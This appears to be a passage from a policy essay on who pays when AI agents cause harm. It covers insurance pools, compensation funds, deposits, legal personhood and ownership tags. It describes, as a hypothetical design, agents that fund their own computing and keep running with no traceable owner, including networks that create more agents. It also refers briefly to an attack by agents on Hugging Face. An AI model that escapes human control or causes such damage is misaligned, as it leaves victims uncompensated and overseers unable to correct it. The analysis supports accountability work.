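Suppose all 1,000 agents run on the same model and share a fault that makes them all fail together once in a hundred years. The expected harm is still £2,000 per firm, but in the year they fail the insurer owes £200 million, which is 80 times its annual premiums. It would have to keep a huge reserve for an event that may never happen, and charge its customers for doing so.

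The insurer also has no good way to know how likely the bad year is. If the chance is 1% a year, the probability of ten years without a disaster is about 90%. If the chance is 5%, the probability is still about 60%. Ten years without a disaster would therefore hardly help the insurer tell which chance is right, although the fair premium is five times higher in the second case. An insurer will not get ten years of experience with one model anyway, because developers replace models much sooner.

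### A fund modelled on nuclear accidents

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst possible accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the current rules, the operator of a large power plant buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such plants must contribute up to about $158 million for each reactor. With more than 90 reactors, these contributions could total about $15 billion. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress has to decide what to do about any remaining harm.

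The developers of the most capable models could share large losses in the same way. Each would lose money through the others' carelessness, so each would have a reason to press for higher safety standards. But there are far fewer such developers than reactors, so if six companies took part, each would have to pledge $2.5 billion to match the nuclear operators' pool. Reactors also need a licence and stay in one place, so the government knows who has to contribute. A developer that released a model for anyone to download and then went out of business would pay nothing.

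The limit on liability also gives companies less reason to take care. If an accident could cost $100 billion and the industry pays at most $15 billion, the public would bear most of the loss in the worst case. Defenders of such a limit can argue that no company could pay the full amount anyway, so victims lose little and gain a guaranteed fund. That argument is weaker for AI, because some AI companies are worth far more than any power company and could pay a good deal themselves.

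A different kind of fund could help victims who never find the owner. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, using money from motor insurers. A similar body for agents could pay the cloud company even if the search for the owner ended at the hosting firm. The cloud company would still have to show that an agent had caused its loss. Careful firms would help pay for harm that careless firms cause, so it makes sense to use such a fund only when tracing has failed.

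### Agents that pay their own way

The search might lead to an agent that no human is running any more. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes a system in which agents could earn and spend money without human help. An agent would create its own cryptographic keys, which would give it a digital wallet without a bank's identity check. A customer would pay the agent's fee into a smart contract, a program that releases the money once it receives proof that the work is done. The agent would then use its earnings to rent computing from suppliers that accept cryptocurrency. If it earned $40 a day and its computing cost $30, it could keep running even if the person who started it died or forgot about it.

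This is only a design. Xu accepts that today's agents depend on a human who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys, and that machines have no drive to survive or prosper. Somebody would have to start the agent and give it a goal, and that person could be liable if a victim found them. The agent would also need a model that no developer could cut off, which probably means one that anybody can download.

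Xu's safeguards mainly protect the people who deal with the agent. The contract holds a customer's fee until the agent does the work, but this does not help a stranger whose server the agent hacks in the process. Agents would also stake their reputation, a score based on past work, and lose some of it if they defaulted, but this would not compensate anyone. Because agents would issue their own identities, one with a ruined reputation could start again under a new name, though it would have to build up its score from nothing.

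A deposit of real money would do more for the stranger. Before an agent could trade in a marketplace or rent computing, somebody would have to lodge, say, £10,000 with an independent body, which could pay victims without knowing who owned the agent. California has a comparable rule for driverless cars, whose makers must show $5 million in insurance, a bond or their own funds before testing them on public roads. The amount is hard to set, because £10,000 would cover only a twentieth of a £200,000 loss, but requiring the full £200,000 would keep out most small businesses. An agent could also avoid the deposit by working where nobody requires one.

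### Sorting agents by danger and ownership

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. They sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone owns them, borrowing from medieval English law, which treated animals differently on the same two grounds.

| | Somebody can answer for it | Nobody can answer for it |
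|---|---|---|
| Low danger | "Pomeranian", such as a city's advice chatbot. The owner corrects its mistakes and compensates people. | "Fox", such as an open-source model that thousands of people have copied. The law mostly tolerates it, but can punish malicious or extremely careless creators. |
| High danger | "Pit bull", such as a driverless car or a system that prioritises emergency patients. Regulators watch it closely and the owner is liable. | "Wolf", such as a network of agents that earn money and create more agents. Regulation keeps it away from anything dangerous. |

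The table is useful because it separates two problems that need different remedies. A dangerous agent with a solvent owner needs supervision, and ordinary liability can address much of the remaining problem. When an agent has no owner, there is nobody to hold liable, so prevention matters more. But it is hard to place a general-purpose agent in a row before something goes wrong. Alice's booking assistant would have seemed to belong in the Pomeranian row until midnight. Harvard Magazine also presents the attack on Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario, but it fits poorly because OpenAI owned the agents and could pay for the damage.

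For agents that nobody can trace to a human, Weinstock suggests liability like a corporation's. The law would treat the agent as a legal person that can own assets and lose them in court, so a victim could sue it without having to prove which human had been careless. The European Parliament had already suggested in 2017 that the law might eventually recognise the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

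The main objection is that the people behind the agent could use it to avoid liability. Suppose an entrepreneur sets up a trading agent as a legal person, leaves £1,000 in its account and takes out £5,000 in profit every month. After a year the agent does £200,000 of damage. The victim wins in court but collects only £1,000, while the entrepreneur keeps £60,000. Corporations already protect their owners in this way, and courts sometimes hold owners liable if they have abused the company, but with an agent, courts might not know whom to hold liable.

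Weinstock would limit this treatment to agents with no traceable human behind them. Anyone a court can identify would then remain liable, but people would also have a reason to make themselves hard to identify. A law could instead require each agent to hold a minimum amount of money and carry insurance, without making the agent a legal person. The money and insurance would then provide most of the compensation.

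Weinstock also proposes digital "dog tags" that would show an agent's owner, permissions and abilities. An owner with something to hide will not tag an agent voluntarily, so the tags would help only if banks, marketplaces and computing providers refused to serve agents without them. Even a self-funding agent has to rent computing power from a supplier, which could require a tag and a deposit before running it.
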